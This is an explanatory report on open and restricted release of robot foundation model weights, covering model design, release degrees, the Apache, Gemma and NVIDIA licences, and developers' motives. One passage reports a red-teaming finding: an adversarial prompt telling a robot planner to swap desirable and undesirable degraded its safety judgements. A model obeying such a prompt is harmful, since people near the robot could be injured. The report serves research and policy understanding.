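# Open and restricted release of robot foundation model weights: licences, safety caveats and misuse

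## What robot model weights are and what it means to release them

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. Its developers train it on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, so that other people can adapt it to a new machine or a new job without programming the machine from scratch. The model stores what it learns in its weights, which are often several billion numbers saved in a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware, alter it and copy it.

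Developers disagree about who should have that file. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up in San Francisco, published the weights of its π0 model online in February 2025. Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models, did the same with its SmolVLA, and so did the chipmaker NVIDIA with its GR00T series. Google DeepMind has offered the Gemini Robotics models that control a robot's movements only to companies it has approved. People have argued for years about whether to release the weights of language models, which produce text and code. How much of that debate applies to robots that move around people depends first on what the file does and doesn't contain.

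### From a camera image to a joint movement

Many of these models are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA begins as a vision-language model, a network trained on web data to connect pictures with words. Developers then train it further on robot recordings to output movements. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model in enough detail to trace a single instruction through it.

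When a two-armed robot is told to "fold the towel", the model receives that instruction, images from three cameras (one on each wrist and one on the base), and 14 numbers that give the current position of every joint and both grippers. A part with 3 billion parameters, taken from an open vision-language model called PaliGemma, processes the images and the words. A much smaller part, the "action expert" with 300 million parameters, handles the joint positions and the movements. The model then outputs an "action chunk" of 50 consecutive commands, each with 14 numbers, which is enough for one second of motion on a robot that takes 50 commands a second.

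The chunk starts as random noise. Given the images, the sentence and the joint positions, the network computes in which direction to shift those random numbers so that they come closer to a movement from its training data. It repeats the shift ten times. In symbols,

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta \, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

where $A$ is the chunk, $o$ is everything the model has received, $v$ is the direction the network computes, and $\tau$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished movement) in steps of $\delta = 0.1$. This method is called flow matching. In training, the team mixed noise into recorded movements and corrected the network whenever its direction missed the way back to the recording. The advantage over predicting one average movement is that a towel has several good places to grip, and the average of them may be a spot with no cloth.

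All of this takes 73 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The robot then carries out the first 25 commands, which takes half a second, before the model takes in new images and computes a new chunk. Slower arms, which run at 20 commands a second, move for 0.8 seconds between updates. The robot folds a towel by repeating this loop many times. When Black and colleagues tested towel folding, they gave one point for the first half-fold, one for the second and one for neatness.

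π0 runs on ordinary hardware, so a person with the weights and a suitable robot needs little else. The model receives no new images during each half-second chunk of actions, so if someone's hand enters the workspace just after a chunk begins, it cannot react until the next set of images arrives.

A newer design, the world action model, replaces the vision-language model with a model trained to predict video. According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, this gives the policy prior knowledge of how scenes evolve. Two open-weight examples are Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), with 7 billion parameters, and Praxis-1, from the video-generation company Runway, with 27 billion.

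### What is in a release

A robot model is made up of at least four things, and a developer can publish any of them without the others.

The base model is the network after its broad first round of training. For π0 that meant more than 10,000 hours of robot data, mostly the company's own, from seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks. The base model can do many things, but only at what the team calls "rudimentary proficiency". A fine-tuned checkpoint is the same network after further training on a smaller, cleaner dataset for one robot or one task, such as towel folding. The code loads the weights, feeds camera images to the network and passes its commands to the robot. Other code handles fine-tuning. The training data are the robot recordings the network learned from.

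Physical Intelligence (2025) published the π0 base model, several fine-tuned checkpoints (including one for towel folding) and both kinds of code. Its list of released materials does not include its own robot recordings, which made up about 91 per cent of the training mixture. Outsiders can therefore run and modify π0, but they cannot rebuild it or inspect most of its training data. Octo and OpenVLA, two earlier models from university-led teams, come closer to complete openness in this respect because their public checkpoints were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a shared public collection of robot data.

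In 2024, base weights varied a lot in how useful they were to someone who downloaded them. Black and colleagues fine-tuned the public Octo and OpenVLA checkpoints on their own robots, and both did worse than small policies the team had trained from scratch on the same task. π0's base weights were a better starting point. Fine-tuning them often beat training the same network from scratch, sometimes by a factor of two, with the largest gains on tasks that resembled the original training data.

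Fine-tuned checkpoints are also harder to move to new hardware than a language model, which works the same way on any computer with enough memory. Physical Intelligence warned that its checkpoints for ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed robot, "might be quite sensitive to overall robot setup", although the company did get them running on an ALOHA station not used in training. It wrote of the release as a whole that π0 "may or may not work for you".

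### The layers above and below the policy

An action policy such as π0 produces a second of movement at a time. A working robot also needs other parts, which are often separate programs, sometimes from different companies.

A planner may sit above the policy and give it instructions. Black and colleagues used a second vision-language model to break "bus the table" into instructions like "pick up the napkin", which π0 then carried out in turn. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, described a similar design at Google DeepMind, in which a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, works out the steps, calls on the VLA for each one and tracks progress until the job is done. The planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text as the model's only output, so the planner can move a robot only if another model or program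 turns that text into motion.

A low-level controller below the policy drives the motors and keeps them within fixed limits. *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) assigns to this level the traditional concerns of robot safety: avoiding obstacles, staying inside the workspace, keeping balance and limiting contact force. These are problems of classical control engineering, and according to the paper, VLAs like Gemini Robotics need to connect to such controllers. If the policy issues a command that would drive a gripper hard into the table, the controller still limits the force.

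Physical safety means keeping force, speed and contact within safe limits. But a controller that works with distances and forces has no information about what the gripper is holding or for whom, so it can't stop a robot from gently handing peanuts to a person with a peanut allergy. Semantic safety means recognising that an instruction, or its likely result, is harmful in context. This requires a model that can interpret the scene and the words. The Gemini Robotics Team gave the peanut example, along with a soft toy on a hot stove and a knife pointing at someone. The team thought there were too many such cases to list, so it trained its planner on questions and answers about them, some drawn from hospital injury records. It also found that an adversarial prompt telling the model to swap its notions of desirable and undesirable made the model's safety judgements worse, and that further training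 and a written set of rules could reduce this effect.

In practice the two kinds of safety overlap. Parada reported that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect a person coming too close and stop the robot, which is a physical protection that depends on a learned model. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes an earlier version of this feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". According to *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, from the newsletter autonomousintelligence, the February 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, took in most of the existing rules on limiting force and keeping robots at a distance from people. It also made safe collaboration a property of the application instead of the machine. A weights file is neither a machine nor an application, so it is hard to see how one could pass or fail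 such a standard before somebody installs it in a particular robot for a particular job.

Downloading policy weights gives the user only one layer of the system. The force limits are on the robot itself and apply whoever made the policy. The robot will refuse harmful instructions only if the developer trained the policy to do so or the user adds a planner that does. Black and colleagues wanted fine-tuning to make π0 dexterous, efficient and robust, and did not list refusing harmful instructions among those goals. Google's robot models inherit some safety training from Gemini, the general model they are built on, but the Gemini safety policies behind that training cover harmful conversation, not harmful movement.

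### Degrees of release

The standard vocabulary for these choices comes from language and image models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. As access becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study a system more easily, but its developer has less control over the risks. Solaiman treats gating, the choice of who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosted or downloadable access.

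For robot models five degrees are enough:

- Private. Only the developer runs the model. π0 was in this state for some months between its announcement in late 2024 and the release of its weights.
- Hosted access. The model stays on the developer's servers. With Runway's *Policy Model*, a customer's robot sends camera frames and joint readings to the cloud and gets predicted actions back.
- Approved testers. The developer picks who may use the model. Google DeepMind calls these people trusted testers or early-access partners.
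- Downloadable with restrictions. Anyone may fetch the weights, but the licence forbids some purposes or some users, for example commercial use.
- Downloadable under a permissive licence. Anyone may fetch the weights and do nearly anything with them, including sell products. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) announced weights on these terms, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

"Open weights" covers both downloadable degrees of release. Neither is fully open in Solaiman's sense, which requires every component, including the training data, to be public.

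Staged release moves a model through these degrees over time. When Runway announced Praxis-1 in *Introducing Praxis-1* in September 2026, only early partners had access. They ran it on a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. Everyone else got access on 11 November. Access is easy to widen but hard to reverse once a model can be downloaded. Solaiman pointed out that a developer can revoke hosted access, whereas downloadable models are hard to track and make it easier for users to remove safety controls.

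Hosting is the usual compromise for language models, but it suits robots less well because an arm in mid-motion can't wait for a server as a chatbot can. It needs its next chunk of actions on time. Parada gave network delay and missing internet connections as the reason for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a VLA that runs on the robot. Testers therefore have a working copy of the model on their own hardware, which in Solaiman's terms looks more like a gated download than hosting. Planners tolerate delay better, and they are also the models Google has opened more widely. In July 2026 it opened its planner to developers through its AI Studio website and kept both action models for early-access partners. Hackster's *Google Aims at Intelligent Robotics, Heralds a Milestone Towards "AGI"* reported the same split for the 1.5 generation.

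The table lists the main releases since 2024. "Downloadable" covers models with either restrictive or permissive licences, because developers use words like "open" and "permissive" loosely. For instance, NVIDIA describes GR00T N1 as open-weight "with permissive licenses", but whether they are permissive depends on the licence text. The entry for Xiaomi's model is based on TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

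| Date | Model | Developer | Degree of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Octo | UC Berkeley and partners | Downloadable |
| June 2024 | OpenVLA | Stanford University and partners | Downloadable |
| February 2025 | π0 | Physical Intelligence | Downloadable |
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics | Google DeepMind | Approved testers |
| March 2025 | GR00T N1 | NVIDIA | Downloadable |
| June 2025 | SmolVLA | Hugging Face | Downloadable |
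| June 2025 | Gemini Robotics On-Device | Google DeepMind | Approved testers |
| September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Google DeepMind | Approved testers |
| September 2025 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (planner) | Google DeepMind | Hosted |
| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2 | Google DeepMind | Approved testers |
| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 (planner) | Google DeepMind | Hosted |
| August 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Xiaomi | Downloadable |
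| September 2026 | FLUX 3 Action | Black Forest Labs | Downloadable |
| September 2026 | Praxis-1, first stage | Runway | Approved testers |
| November 2026 | Praxis-1, second stage | Runway | Downloadable |

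## The case for open release: π0, SmolVLA and Praxis-1

Physical Intelligence released π0 openly on 4 February 2025. In the announcement, the company said it expected general-purpose models to become the normal way of controlling robots, but saw many unanswered questions about how to build them and how people would use them. It wrote that "the robotics community will need to work together", and offered the release as a contribution to that effort. It cited the precedent of open language models, which it believed had led to a "Cambrian explosion" of new applications, research methods and products.

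The company also hoped that other groups would publish larger robot datasets in return. Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but most robot recordings have to be made by someone operating a robot, so one company can't easily gather enough on its own.

Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said developers can't predict how good a foundation model will be until people try it, so the company opens its models to ensure that "we are not the only ones testing it". He was speaking in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. He said outsiders had since applied the models to driving, surgical robots and agriculture, a wider range than the company had imagined.

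Open weights let other groups test a policy on robots its developer does not own, which is probably the best argument for open release that is specific to robots. Physical Intelligence had trained π0 on seven set-ups. Before the release, collaborators ran openpi, the company's software for π0, in rooms that were not in the training data, at sites including the University of Montreal, the University of Washington and the Korean institute KAIST. Hugging Face also rewrote the code for PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework.

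### Warnings about performance

The caveats that came with π0 are about whether the model will work. The company had developed it for its own robots, which differ from common research platforms such as ALOHA and DROID (a set-up with a single Franka arm). It called the release an "experiment" and did not expect every attempt at adapting the model to succeed. It offered the fine-tuned checkpoints as demonstrations and advised against training them further, with some exceptions for DROID. The announcement does not discuss misuse or the risk of a robot injuring someone.

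Physical Intelligence's *openpi* repository holds the code and links to the weights. In September 2025 the company added π0.5, which works better in unfamiliar surroundings, but left the caveats unchanged. The troubleshooting table covers memory shortages, failed downloads and training problems, but has no advice for someone whose robot arm moves dangerously. The only passage marked "WARNING" is about a patch that permanently alters a software library on the user's computer.

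Research code rarely comes with workplace safety advice, and the robot's own force limits still apply, but Hausman's examples make the lack of guidance harder to dismiss. In the same interview, he said that tasks where failure could be "really catastrophic" might not be the best ones to deploy on yet, and that homes raised privacy and safety concerns. He went on to cite driving and surgery, where failure could obviously be catastrophic, among the unexpected uses of the open models. He may have meant experiments in one remark and commercial use in the other, but the people who download the weights get no guidance on how the company would separate the two.

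### The two licences on π0

openpi comes under the Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence. It lets anyone copy, modify, publish and sell the work, free of charge and for any purpose. It also includes permission to use any patents of the contributors that the work necessarily relies on, though a user who sues over patents in the work loses that permission. Anyone who passes the work on must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. They don't have to publish their changes. No user or purpose is off limits, so an arms manufacturer has the same permission as a hospital.

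The rest of the licence mostly protects the developer. Users receive the work "as is", with no warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose, and assume the risks of using it. The contributors accept no liability for damages unless the law requires it or they have agreed to it in writing. These terms are an agreement between the developer and the user, which a bystander injured by a robot has not accepted.

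π0 has a second set of terms because of how the team built it. Its vision-language part, PaliGemma, belongs to Google's Gemma family, and the team trained those weights further instead of starting from nothing. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* apply to any modification of Gemma and to any work based on it. The *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint*, an unofficial conversion of the π0 weights, therefore includes both the Apache licence and the Gemma terms, as distributed with openpi.

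The Gemma terms are much stricter than Apache 2.0. They allow commercial use, but anyone who shares a modified version must include Google's use restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the recipients and give them a copy of the terms. If a user breaks the agreement, Google can end it, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", uses that it reasonably believes break the terms, though it is unclear how it would do so when the weights are stored on someone else's hardware.

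A separate document, Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified in February 2024, lists the forbidden uses. It bars people from generating content that infringes others' rights, and from using Gemma or its derivatives to "perform or facilitate dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities". The word "perform" seems to cover using a robot to hurt someone. But Google evidently wrote the policy with text in mind, since the first examples under that heading include content related to child sexual abuse.

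Physical Intelligence added no use restrictions of its own when it released π0. The only ones that apply come from Google, which had no part in the release and limits its own robot action models to approved testers.

Google has revised the terms since π0 came out, most recently on 1 April 2026, but the clause that brings in the Prohibited Use Policy is the same in the April 2024, March 2025 and current versions. Gemma 4, a newer generation, has a separate licence. A team that builds its next robot model on Gemma 4 would have to read that licence instead, but π0 and π0.5 stay under the old terms because their weights descend from PaliGemma.

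Someone who downloads a copy may not learn any of this. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, the card for its converted version of that model, lists the licence as "gemma". But Hugging Face's *Model Card for pi0*, which a staff member uploaded with a fine-tuned π0, lists it as "apache-2.0" and doesn't mention Gemma. Much of that card looks like a template, so the label is more likely a default setting than a legal judgement. Even so, someone who read only that card would conclude that every use is allowed.

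### SmolVLA and the cost of entry

Hugging Face's case for open robotics starts with cost. Its *SmolVLA* model, released in June 2025, has 450 million parameters, about a seventh as many as π0. A later version of the model card, which the user yrrhall copied in *SmolVLA (LeRobot)*, describes a model for "affordable robotics" that people can train on a single graphics processor and run on consumer hardware. The card says "community-driven data" lets the model match the performance of much larger ones.

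The cost difference is mostly in training. openpi's models also run on a consumer GPU, with a little over 8 GB of memory. Fully fine-tuning them takes more than 70 GB, which requires a data-centre GPU, but training only a small set of added weights takes about 22.5 GB. A school or a hobbyist with one cheap arm can more plausibly afford SmolVLA.

SmolVLA is also closer than π0 to the shared effort that Physical Intelligence described. Hugging Face maintains LeRobot, an open library that people use to record demonstrations on their own robots, train policies on them and upload both. SmolVLA's training data includes recordings from these users, and anyone can now use the model as a starting point for their own policy. Most of π0's training data consists of Physical Intelligence's own recordings, which remain private. LeRobot now runs π0 and π0.5 as well as SmolVLA, and Runway shipped Praxis-1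 with LeRobot support.

The card states a modest limit. The model is intended as a base "to fine tune on your specific use case", so a buyer of a new arm shouldn't expect the model to do useful work before further training.

SmolVLA's original model card had no licence field. In *Open source License info*, hongjianfan, who wanted to fine-tune the model for a conference demonstration, asked Hugging Face to add a licence. Without one, users have no clear permission to modify or redistribute a model they can download, which mainly deters careful users. Mixpeek's model directory entry, *smolvla_base*, now lists SmolVLA under Apache 2.0 and gives its starting point as SmolVLM2, Hugging Face's own vision-language model. Unlike π0, SmolVLA therefore did not inherit Google's terms.

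### Praxis-1 and American leadership

Runway's argument is partly about national interest. When it announced Praxis-1 in September 2026, Runway wrote that US leadership in "physical AI" was critical to regaining the lead in manufacturing, raising productivity and securing the country and its allies. It argued that this leadership would require more investment, and more openness and interoperability than American robot models then offered.

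Runway's release post of 11 November repeated this reasoning and said more about robot makers. Runway wrote that open weights let hardware developers "run, inspect and adapt" the model on their own terms. It released the weights, inference code and fine-tuning code under Apache 2.0. Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters, far more than π0, but Runway supports it on hardware ranging from data-centre processors to Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA computer that fits on the robot.

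The part about robot makers is the stronger of the two. A manufacturer that builds a product on a hosted model depends on the host's prices, uptime and survival. It also depends on the host not changing the model, whereas downloaded weights change only when the manufacturer changes them. A robot may move differently under a new version, so a manufacturer that has tested it beside people would need to repeat some of that testing.

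The argument that open release supports American leadership is weaker, because Apache 2.0 gives a company in Shenzhen the same rights as one in Ohio. Open weights could still serve US interests if robot makers elsewhere built on American models and tools. Runway calls open models a "compounding advantage" but doesn't explain why the advantage would build up mainly in the United States.

Runway said more about safety than Physical Intelligence had. In September it described its trials with early partners as a way to ensure "both efficacy and safety" and to close gaps before general release. In its November post, Runway reported success rates on two benchmarks but did not describe its safety testing or the results. Outsiders can't tell from the post whether the partners discovered a hazard, or whether Runway would have delayed the release if they had.

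### The models Physical Intelligence kept

Physical Intelligence released the weights for π0 about three months after announcing the model, and for π0.5 about five months after its announcement. It has not released weights for their successors. According to its list of posts, π\*0.6, a version that improves through practice on real robots, appeared in November 2025, and π0.7 in April 2026. When the company described its model range in October 2026, it linked only π0 and π0.5 to openpi.

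Physical Intelligence doesn't appear to have explained the change. *π0.7* (2026) came with a research paper and a contact email for companies interested in collaborating, with no mention of weights. In an earlier post about its commercial partners, Physical Intelligence (2026) said that roboticists should be able to use its models as software developers use language models through an API, which means hosted access.

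That service opened in beta in October. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes how customers upload recordings from their robots, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and run it over the internet. The company's stated reasons were practical: many robotics firms lack the computing power and data pipelines to adapt a downloaded model, and a hosted service lets the company provide its newest models quickly.

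Physical Intelligence uses much of the argument for openness to support its API as well. It wrote that construction, surgery and warehouse work each need a whole company, and that the task becomes insurmountable if every one of them must solve physical intelligence from scratch. It said that offering its models through the API would speed up the growth of robotics and teach the company more about what they can do. It gave similar reasons for opening π0, and Hausman made a similar point about outside testers. If a hosted model can deliver these benefits, they are a weaker argument for publishing weights than they first seemed.

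A hosted model depends on a network connection and on its provider. The company acknowledged that some early users had connectivity problems. Researchers also need the weights if they want to examine the neural network or alter it in ways the service doesn't support.

Caution about physical harm doesn't seem to explain the move to hosting either. The API announcement includes an autonomous wheel loader in Utah that loads material into a dump truck with nobody in the cab. A company that withheld its weights mainly for safety would be unlikely to promote their use in heavy machinery.

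Other developers can still try to copy the newer models. *OpenPIE-0.6* is an independent version of π0.6 with downloadable weights. Its developer, exla-ai, trained it with Recap, the practice-based method that Physical Intelligence had described publicly. It is probably weaker than the original because exla-ai did not have the company's private recordings.

### Commercial motives

Open release can help all three companies sell their products. The market research firm Sacra, in *Physical Intelligence open source flywheel*, interprets the π0 release as Physical Intelligence's attempt to become "the default learning layer across many robot types". In its account, outside developers adapt the model to new machines and tasks, and what they learn improves the company's core product.

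The first half of this is plausible, but the second half needs qualifying because a downloaded model doesn't send data back to its developer. Physical Intelligence learns from openpi users only what they choose to publish or report, which may be why the announcement asked everyone who tried the models for feedback.

Closer partners provide much more. Weave, which folds laundry with robots, let Physical Intelligence add its recordings to the training data for π0.6. By Weave's account, its robots then missed 42 per cent fewer grasps and needed half as many human interventions. These figures come from a chosen partner writing on Physical Intelligence's website, so they are not independent evidence. Even so, such results could lead a company short of robot data to prefer partners and hosted customers to anonymous downloaders.

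Physical Intelligence was open about its own interest in releasing π0. The announcement said that users' experience could guide the company's work, and it invited firms to get in touch about customised models. When asked in the Sequoia interview what the company would sell, Hausman replied, "The real answer is we don't know yet." He argued that robotics start-ups which commit to one application early tend to cut corners and end up as, for example, warehouse-picking companies. On that view, releasing the models widely helps the company find out what they are good for before it chooses a business.

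Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported in October that the company was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion and a new round of at least $1 billion. This gives Physical Intelligence an obvious reason to charge for its best models instead of releasing them openly, and investors may soon press it to do so.

Runway's commercial interests are just as clear. Its release post directs anyone planning a deployment to its robotics team, and the company sells hosted access to a robot policy. Hugging Face benefits more generally, because every model and dataset people share through LeRobot makes its platform more useful.

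A company's motives for releasing weights don't make the arguments for openness wrong, since a laboratory that adapts π0 to its own arm benefits regardless. The motives matter more for predicting future releases, because a developer that opens its weights to attract users can stop once it has enough. Physical Intelligence can't withdraw the copies of π0 and π0.5 that people already hold, but those models are at least one generation old. On the benchmark that Runway cited, π0.5 now succeeds on 28 per cent of attempts and Praxis-1 on 46 per cent.

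## The case for open release under the developer's own terms: NVIDIA GR00T

NVIDIA has kept publishing its robot models for longer than Physical Intelligence did. Between March 2025 and April 2026 it released the weights of four generations of GR00T, its series for humanoid robots, and in November 2026 it promised a fifth. It also says more about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Physical Intelligence released π0 under a standard software licence and gave no safety guidance. NVIDIA writes its own licences, and its model cards make the user responsible for testing the model, adding guardrails and deciding whether it suits the job. Its two most recent licences also require the user to indemnify NVIDIA against third-party claims.

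Part of this arrangement has a sound engineering reason. A company that publishes weights can't know whether they will run a desktop arm or a humanoid that carries heavy boxes past people. The integrator, which builds the model into a working robot, knows the machine, the room and the people who walk through it. But the arrangement also suits NVIDIA, which gains from wide use of the model and passes on most of the risk.

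### Why NVIDIA publishes the weights

NVIDIA's most concrete reason for open release is cost. According to The Robot Report, the company argues that building more capable robots normally takes enormous capital and expertise, and that open models let developers skip the expensive first round of training. When it brought GR00T N1.7 to Hugging Face's LeRobot library, NVIDIA added that datasets, simulators, computing power and validation tools for robots are still costly and fragmented. It said open-source AI had shown how quickly developers innovate when they share such resources.

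NVIDIA also argues that open models give their users control. Briski (2026) wrote in October, in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, that organisations can customise these models with local data and run them on infrastructure they control. Six weeks later in Washington, NVIDIA presented more open models, including GR00T 2, as a way "to advance U.S. technology leadership". e-works' Chinese version of the press release, *NVIDIA 开放模型推动企业与行业前沿发展*, does not include that phrase. The leadership claim has the same weakness as Runway's, because foreign rivals can download the weights too.

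Selling hardware is the more obvious motive. In the README for the N1.7 code, NVIDIA asks for a GPU with at least 16 GB of memory to run the model and recommends 40 GB or more to fine-tune it. Every GPU it gives as an example is an NVIDIA product. NVIDIA can therefore earn money from a model it gives away, and has less need than Physical Intelligence to start charging for the model.

Free weights are harder on companies whose only product is a robot model. In *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (roughly, "NVIDIA's summer, winter for robot-model companies?"), the Chinese journalist 易 (2026) described such start-ups as under pressure from both NVIDIA's open models and general-purpose models that can now control robots directly.

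### The research-only versions

NVIDIA advertised "permissive licenses" for the first model, GR00T N1, but they did not allow commercial use. The model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *GR00T N1 2B* (2025), listed only an "Nvidia License".

In 2025, park10 asked on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, whether a company could build GR00T's weights into a product. park10 wanted to fine-tune the model for industrial robots and sell the result, but had noticed that the code was under Apache 2.0 and the weights were not. The reply, after a check with NVIDIA's internal team, was that a company could not use the weights in production, because restrictions on the data NVIDIA had used for pre-training limited the licence to research. When park10 asked whether a company could request a separate commercial licence, the answer was "Not currently – it's a data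 issue, not a license choice".

The strictest terms NVIDIA has put on GR00T came from the suppliers of some of its training data and were not a safety measure. Similarly, the only use restrictions on π0 came from Google through PaliGemma. GR00T N1's research-only condition would have allowed a laboratory to run the model on a powerful humanoid next to its own staff, but not a company to sell a slow, harmless sorting arm that used it.

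GR00T N1.5 followed in June 2025. Its model card first described it as "ready for commercial/non-commercial use" but linked to a licence file with "Noncommercial-License-22Mar2022" in its name. An edit by youliangt, in *Update README.md*, changed the description to "non-commercial use" and kept the same licence link. The terms had not changed, but anyone who had relied on the earlier description could have started work on a product they had no right to sell. After the correction, NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.5-3B* still listed "Startups & Companies" among the intended users.

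With N1.6, NVIDIA dropped the sentence about commercial use. NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.6-3B* again names the "Nvidia License", while a companion page, *Safety & Security*, instructs users to "Abide by the NSCL V1 License". Neither page defines the abbreviation, which presumably stands for NVIDIA Source Code License. The model was still popular, with nearly 33,000 downloads in the preceding month according to one copy of its card.

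### N1.7 and the question of which licence applies

NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7 in early access on 17 April 2026 and made the licence a selling point. In *EARLY ACCESS*, a notice on the developer forum, NVIDIA told people who had been testing GR00T in research that the release "removes the licensing barrier for moving to deployment". This implies that N1.6 had not been free for production use.

NVIDIA did not explain in its announcements how it solved the data problem. It had replaced the vision-language part of the model with its own Cosmos-Reason2-2B and added 20,854 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands. These changes may have made the restricted recordings unnecessary, or NVIDIA may have obtained the rights to them.

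The licence terms were still confusing. The README describes N1.7 as "fully commercially licensable under Apache 2.0", and an NVIDIA developer guide to the GR00T platform also lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0. But a user's copy of NVIDIA's model card, which sets out the terms for the weights, names the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement. In *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, hrayo712 noted the same mismatch between GitHub and the card and asked NVIDIA to clarify, but the thread shows no reply.

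The most likely explanation is the one park10 had found a year earlier, that Apache 2.0 covers the code and NVIDIA's own terms cover the weights. The notice at the end of the README is the standard one for source code. But the guide plainly refers to the model, and a company that had to defend its choice in court could cite NVIDIA's own words. Following the model card is safer because it was published with the weights and its terms are stricter.

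Both licences allow commercial use, but NVIDIA's requires every user to protect the developer against claims. Apache 2.0 requires this only of users who have offered their own customers a warranty or similar support. A robot manufacturer would notice the difference, though a hobbyist may never do so.

### The 2025 licence and the 2026 agreement

NVIDIA has two sets of open-model terms with almost the same name. The N1.7 model card lists the Open Model License Agreement (the "2025 licence"), last changed on 24 October 2025. The other is the Open Model Agreement (the "2026 agreement"), released on 2 April 2026.

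| | 2025 licence | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Yes | Yes |
| Can the user's rights end? | Yes, on several stated grounds | Described as irrevocable, but a user who sues over infringement loses them |
| Removing a guardrail | Ends the user's rights unless a similar one replaces it | No clause |
| NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI terms | Use must be consistent with them | No clause |
| New terms from NVIDIA | Possible where law or regulation requires; users must accept them or stop | No clause |
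| Passing on the model | Include the licence and a notice; credit NVIDIA Cosmos where it applies | Include the licence and keep existing notices |
| Warranty | None | None |
| Claims by outsiders | User indemnifies NVIDIA | User indemnifies NVIDIA |

The guardrail clause comes closest to a safety rule. In the 2025 licence, NVIDIA ends the rights of anyone who bypasses, disables or weakens a guardrail "contained in the Model" without a substantially similar one that suits their use. The definition of a guardrail includes "any technical limitation", and the model includes its configuration files, so a speed cap in one of those files would probably count.

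The clause may barely apply to GR00T. The N1.7 card describes no guardrail inside the model and tells users to add their own before deployment. The force limits in a robot's controller are not part of the model either. A company that never adds a guardrail has not removed one, so it keeps its rights under this clause. The clause makes more sense for a language model trained to refuse certain requests.

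The ethics clause is also weaker than it sounds. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI*, a page of terms from June 2024, "encourages" users to meet their industry's legal and ethical standards, take reasonable steps against bias and harm to others, and tell their own users about a product's limits. It prohibits only purposes that break the law, such as illegal surveillance, biometric data collection and harassment. This covers using a robot to attack someone, which is already a crime, but a company that lawfully builds armed robots breaks none of the prohibitions. The clause adds a contractual penalty to the legal one, though NVIDIA may not be able to find the offender and impose it.

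The 2025 licence is "revocable", but only if a user removes a guardrail, sues someone for infringement over the model, or refuses terms that NVIDIA has updated to comply with the law. The last of these grounds could hurt a manufacturer with robots already at work, since it would have to accept conditions it hasn't seen yet or switch the robots off. The 2026 agreement removes that risk, but it also removes a way for NVIDIA to pass new safety duties on to existing users if a regulator demands them.

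NVIDIA's agreement (2026) keeps nearly everything that protects the company. Its disclaimers of warranty and liability are much like those that came with π0. The indemnity covers "any claim by any third party" related to someone's use or distribution of the model, a modified version or the output. If a warehouse robot running a fine-tuned GR00T breaks a worker's arm and the worker sues NVIDIA, the contract on its face requires the company that deployed the model to cover what the claim costs NVIDIA. Because the clause also covers distribution, a university group that posts its own fine-tuned version could owe NVIDIA money over a robot it has never seen. How effective such clauses are against injured people, or against a laboratory with no money, depends on liability law.

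The agreement gives no reason for the changes. Much of its wording follows Apache 2.0, which suggests that NVIDIA wanted terms that corporate lawyers would recognise and accept, but it is slightly less generous on patents. Apache 2.0 expressly grants a patent licence, and the 2025 licence used patent language in letting users "make, have made, sell" the model. The 2026 agreement lists only acts such as copying, adapting and distributing, so a robot maker concerned about NVIDIA's patents would have reason to ask whether the agreement covers them.

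The safety conditions NVIDIA dropped probably did little to make robots safer, but the terms now leave almost all protection of the public to the user and the law.

### The terms for each checkpoint

NVIDIA released N1.7 fifteen days after the date on the new agreement, but its card lists the older licence, as does the card for a surgical version, *GR00T-H-N1.7*. The first GR00T checkpoint clearly under the new terms seems to be NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026), released on 1 July. NVIDIA fine-tuned it on 402 demonstrations of a Unitree G1 humanoid moving an apple to a plate.

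| Model | Released | Terms for the weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 | March 2025 | "Nvidia License" | No, research only |
| GR00T N1.5 | June 2025 | "Nvidia License", linked to a 2022 non-commercial licence | No |
| GR00T N1.6 | After N1.5 | "Nvidia License" on the card, "NSCL V1" on the safety page | Not stated, probably no |
| GR00T N1.7, base model | April 2026 | 2025 licence on the card, Apache 2.0 in the README and developer guide | Yes |
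| GR00T N1.7, apple task | July 2026 | 2026 agreement | Yes |
| GR00T 2 | Planned for December 2026 | No licence announced by mid-November | Unknown |

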